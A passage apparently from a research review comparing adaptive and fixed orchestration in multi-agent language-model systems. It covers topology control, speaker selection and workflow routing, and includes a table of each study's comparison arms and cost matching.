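Some studies contain parts of this test. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compares ways of choosing whose answers each debater reads. All the methods used the same number of links and rounds and a similar number of tokens. Choosing two different peers at random each round gave a higher average accuracy than three adaptive controllers and a method with learned links. DyTopo, by contrast, beat random links. This may be because its agents have specialized roles, which could make it matter more whose messages they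 read.

*Consilience* (2026) tests agents that hold different private information, keeping the controller's chosen action, such as asking for new evidence, and changing only the rule for picking the speaker. This isolates the choice of speaker well, although the action can still depend on the state. *MASBench* (2026) includes a version that sends messages to random teammates and one in which a language model picks the recipient. The model can also send nothing, so the two versions may differ in how much the agents communicate.

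*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compares hand-built workflows with an agent that has the same tools but chooses each step as it goes. The fixed workflows usually did better and cost less than half as much on average. Researchers had tuned the workflows by hand on validation data, so the result is evidence that a carefully built fixed procedure can beat a flexible one, but it doesn't show that flexibility itself is harmful.

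Other results suggest that adaptation mainly saves resources. In *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), removing the runtime controller changed accuracy by at most 0.38 points, but raised response times by 16.5% to 21.1% and costs by 16.0% to 25.2%. *DynaFlow* (2026) uses a form of per-task selection, training a main agent to decide whether a question needs a team. It answered 47.1% of questions directly and used 41% fewer helpers than when it always had to use a team, with almost the same accuracy (87.9% and 88.1%).

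The table lists the comparison arms in the main studies. It leaves out rival systems with different agents, because comparing against them cannot isolate the effect of adaptation.

| Study | What can change during a run | Comparison arms | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues (Puppeteer) | Next agent, stopping | Same controller before training | Not matched |
| Xu and colleagues (MeterRouter) | Next agent, model, links, stopping | Fixed graphs with learned models; random models | Matched for random models |
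| Lu and colleagues (DyTopo) | Links, stopping | Random links | Same number of links |
| *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* | Links | Random peers; fixed ring | Nearly matched |
| Huang and colleagues (MANTA) | One revision of the team | Per-task selection without revision | 39% more tokens with revision |
| Gong and colleagues (SPLICE) | One new link | Original workflow, run again | Matched |
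| Dochkina | Agents' roles and participation | Fixed order; plan made in advance | Not matched |
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing in the structure | Five fixed structures | Partly matched |

None of these experiments has a complete set of arms, and none includes a controller that is given the wrong state. SPLICE controls best for spending, but it tests a single repair after the team has finished rather than a controller that chooses every turn. Puppeteer's missing arms would be relatively easy to add, because the program could run the same agents in a fixed or random order without retraining them.
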